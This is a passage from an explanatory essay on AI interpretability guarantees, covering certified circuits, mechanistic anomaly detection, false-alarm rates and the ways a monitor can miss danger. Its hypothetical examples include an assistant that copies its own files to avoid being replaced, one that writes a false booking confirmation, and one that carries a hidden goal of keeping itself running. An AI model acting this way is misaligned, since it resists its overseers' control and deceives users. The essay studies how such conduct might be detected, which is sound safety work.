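where f is the model's output, g is the circuit's output with the omitted parts fixed, and δ is the largest difference allowed. The left side is the size of r(z), so the certificate limits the remainder on infinitely many inputs at once. To check it, Hadad and colleagues join the model and the circuit into one network with a shared input, then give this network to a verifier, a program that can prove limits on a network's output.

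They can also certify a circuit against changes in the omitted parts, keeping the image fixed while those parts take any values they could take on some input in the region. This covers far more than mean ablation, which tests one set of values. Circuits found by the usual sampling methods did much worse, and even infinitesimal changes to the input could make them disagree with the model.

Their work also shows that the smallest circuit is not always the safest. In a toy example, part 1 gives the right answer, while parts 2 and 3 compute the same thing and cancel each other out. A circuit with all three parts fails if only part 2 or only part 3 is removed, but still works if both are. The smallest faithful circuit is part 1 alone, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues' rule would keep all three parts. The smaller circuit is harmless here because parts 2 and 3 cancel exactly on every input. If they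 cancelled only on familiar inputs, a researcher who had kept only part 1 would have no warning that the other two could affect the network's output on unfamiliar ones.

The certificates hold only inside the chosen regions. A slightly altered photograph may lie inside one, but a picture of something new will not. The idea would be harder to use for text. Changing one word usually moves the embeddings far, so a small region around a sentence probably contains no other sentence. The experiments used image models commonly used to test verifiers, which are much smaller than current language models.

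### Monitoring the explanation

If researchers can neither remove the leftover nor limit it, they might still notice when it starts to matter. The Alignment Research Center proposed doing this with mechanistic anomaly detection, which doesn't require knowing what the unexplained part does. Researchers explain why a model behaves as it does on a trusted set of inputs, then check whether the same explanation accounts for its behaviour on each new input. If it doesn't, the system raises an alarm, and the developer can block the output or ask a person to review it.

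The simplest version compares the model's output with the explanation's prediction and raises an alarm when they differ by more than some threshold:

|f(x) − g(x)| > threshold

In the example of the assistant that reads an email about its own replacement, the explained representation of the request contributes 4 to the score for doing as the user asked on trusted requests, and the remainder stays between −1 and 1. An alarm that goes off when the size of the remainder exceeds 1.5 is not triggered by any of these requests. When the email activates an unexplained mechanism that contributes −6, the alarm goes off before the assistant copies its files.

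This version misses cases in which the output is normal but the reason for it has changed. Suppose that on trusted requests, the assistant shows the user a booking confirmation because the hotel has confirmed the booking. On a new request, the booking fails and the assistant writes a false confirmation. The text is the same, so comparing outputs may not reveal the change. An explanation of the steps inside the model could show that the confirmation no longer depends on the hotel's reply.

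*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) gives mechanistic anomaly detection as one motivation for the centre's theoretical work. A heuristic estimator is a procedure that makes a best guess about a quantity, such as a network's average output, from a list of arguments, and revises the guess when someone adds another argument. The arguments do not have to amount to a proof, and people do not have to understand them. In principle, a computer could use this method to check explanations far too large for anyone to read. The method would also avoid the worst-case assumptions that ruin compact proofs, but it would not give the guarantee that a proof does.

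Some of the experiments described earlier show how well parts of this idea might work. Huang and colleagues' counterfactual simulation similarly flags an answer when the known mechanism does not reproduce it. It separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly on Chinese names, but on the reworded Harry Potter request it rated a randomly chosen right answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen wrong one about 23% of the time.

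The replacement scores in *Circuit-Diff* are more encouraging, because they fell sharply only on the facts that Friedman and Song edited. But those edits changed the model's weights, and a monitor has to detect new behaviour when the weights stay the same.

### False alarms

Most unfamiliar inputs are harmless. A user may write in another language, paste in a legal contract or invent a word. If the explanation doesn't cover these cases, the monitor will flag them along with the dangerous ones.

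For example, a monitor that measured the overlap between the Pythia SAE's main directions and the active ones would probably have flagged the financial filings that Lim and colleagues tested, although the SAE's reconstruction did no more harm there than usual. A monitor that tracked error nodes would have flagged the disguised request for password-stealing software, which the model correctly refused.

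Even a low rate of false alarms is a problem when real danger is rare. Suppose one input in a million activates a dangerous mechanism, and the monitor catches every case but also flags 1% of harmless inputs. It would raise about 10,000 false alarms for each real one. At a rate of 0.01%, it would still raise about 100. A developer can raise the threshold to get fewer alarms, but the monitor will miss more real cases. The false-alarm rate on familiar text is also a poor guide to the rate on a new kind of text.

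Current explanations may be too incomplete for a strict monitor. When transcoders replaced the MLPs in Anthropic's 18-layer model, the resulting model agreed with the original on only half of the moderately difficult tokens. If agreement on each token were independent, a passage with ten such tokens would match throughout only about once in 1,000 times. A monitor that required a match on every token would then block nearly every such passage. A monitor with a much looser threshold would detect a dangerous mechanism only if its effect were larger than the ordinary error.

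### Errors that look ordinary

A dangerous input may also leave the size of the error unchanged. Engels and colleagues could predict most of the variation in SAE error size from the activation, so a monitor could flag errors whose size differs from the prediction. But errors of the same size can carry different information, such as information about grammar on one prompt and harmful intent on another.

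Averages can also hide the problem. A monitor based on the average change in loss would not have distinguished familiar text from the prompts that Lim and colleagues used to make Pythia-1.4B state falsehoods. But those prompts may not have made the SAE's reconstruction any worse, in which case this kind of monitor had nothing to detect.

The mechanism that later causes harm may already be active on the trusted inputs. If the assistant carries out requests in order to keep itself running, a sufficiently complete explanation of its normal behaviour would include this goal, perhaps without anyone recognising it. Copying its files to avoid being replaced would serve the same goal, so it may not count as an anomaly. If the explanation were less complete and covered only helpfulness, the monitor would be more likely to flag the copying. A monitor therefore works best when harmful behaviour depends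 on something the model does not use in normal operation.

### How the guarantees compare

The approaches differ in how much they guarantee, and the sizes of the models in these studies span six orders of magnitude.

| Approach | What it guarantees | On which inputs | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter decomposition (Bushnaq and colleagues) | The parts and Δ add up to the weights | All | 67 million parameters |
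| Neuron circuits (Arora and colleagues) | Nothing, though the measured faithfulness is high | Tested on new sentences from the same templates | 8 billion parameters |
| Compact proofs (Gross and colleagues) | A minimum accuracy | All possible inputs, weighted equally | 8,320 parameters |
| Certified circuits (Hadad and colleagues) | A maximum size for the remainder | Small regions around chosen images | Small image models |
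| Anomaly detection | No guarantee of catching every danger | Any input that the model receives | Any size, if a good enough explanation exists |

The parts in the first row add up to the weights on every input, but this is arithmetic and does not show that anyone understands the parts. The claim that the unimportant parts can be removed safely is more useful, but the evidence for it comes from tests on familiar text.

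Developers could combine certificates with monitoring. A certificate covers a known region of inputs, and a monitor can easily check whether a new input lies inside it. The developer could then use the model's answer inside the region and send the rest to a person or a simpler system. This would be safe as long as the explained part behaves well, because the certificate limits what the remainder can add. But people usually want a large model because it can handle requests that nobody prepared for, and most of those would fall outside any region that current verifiers can certify.
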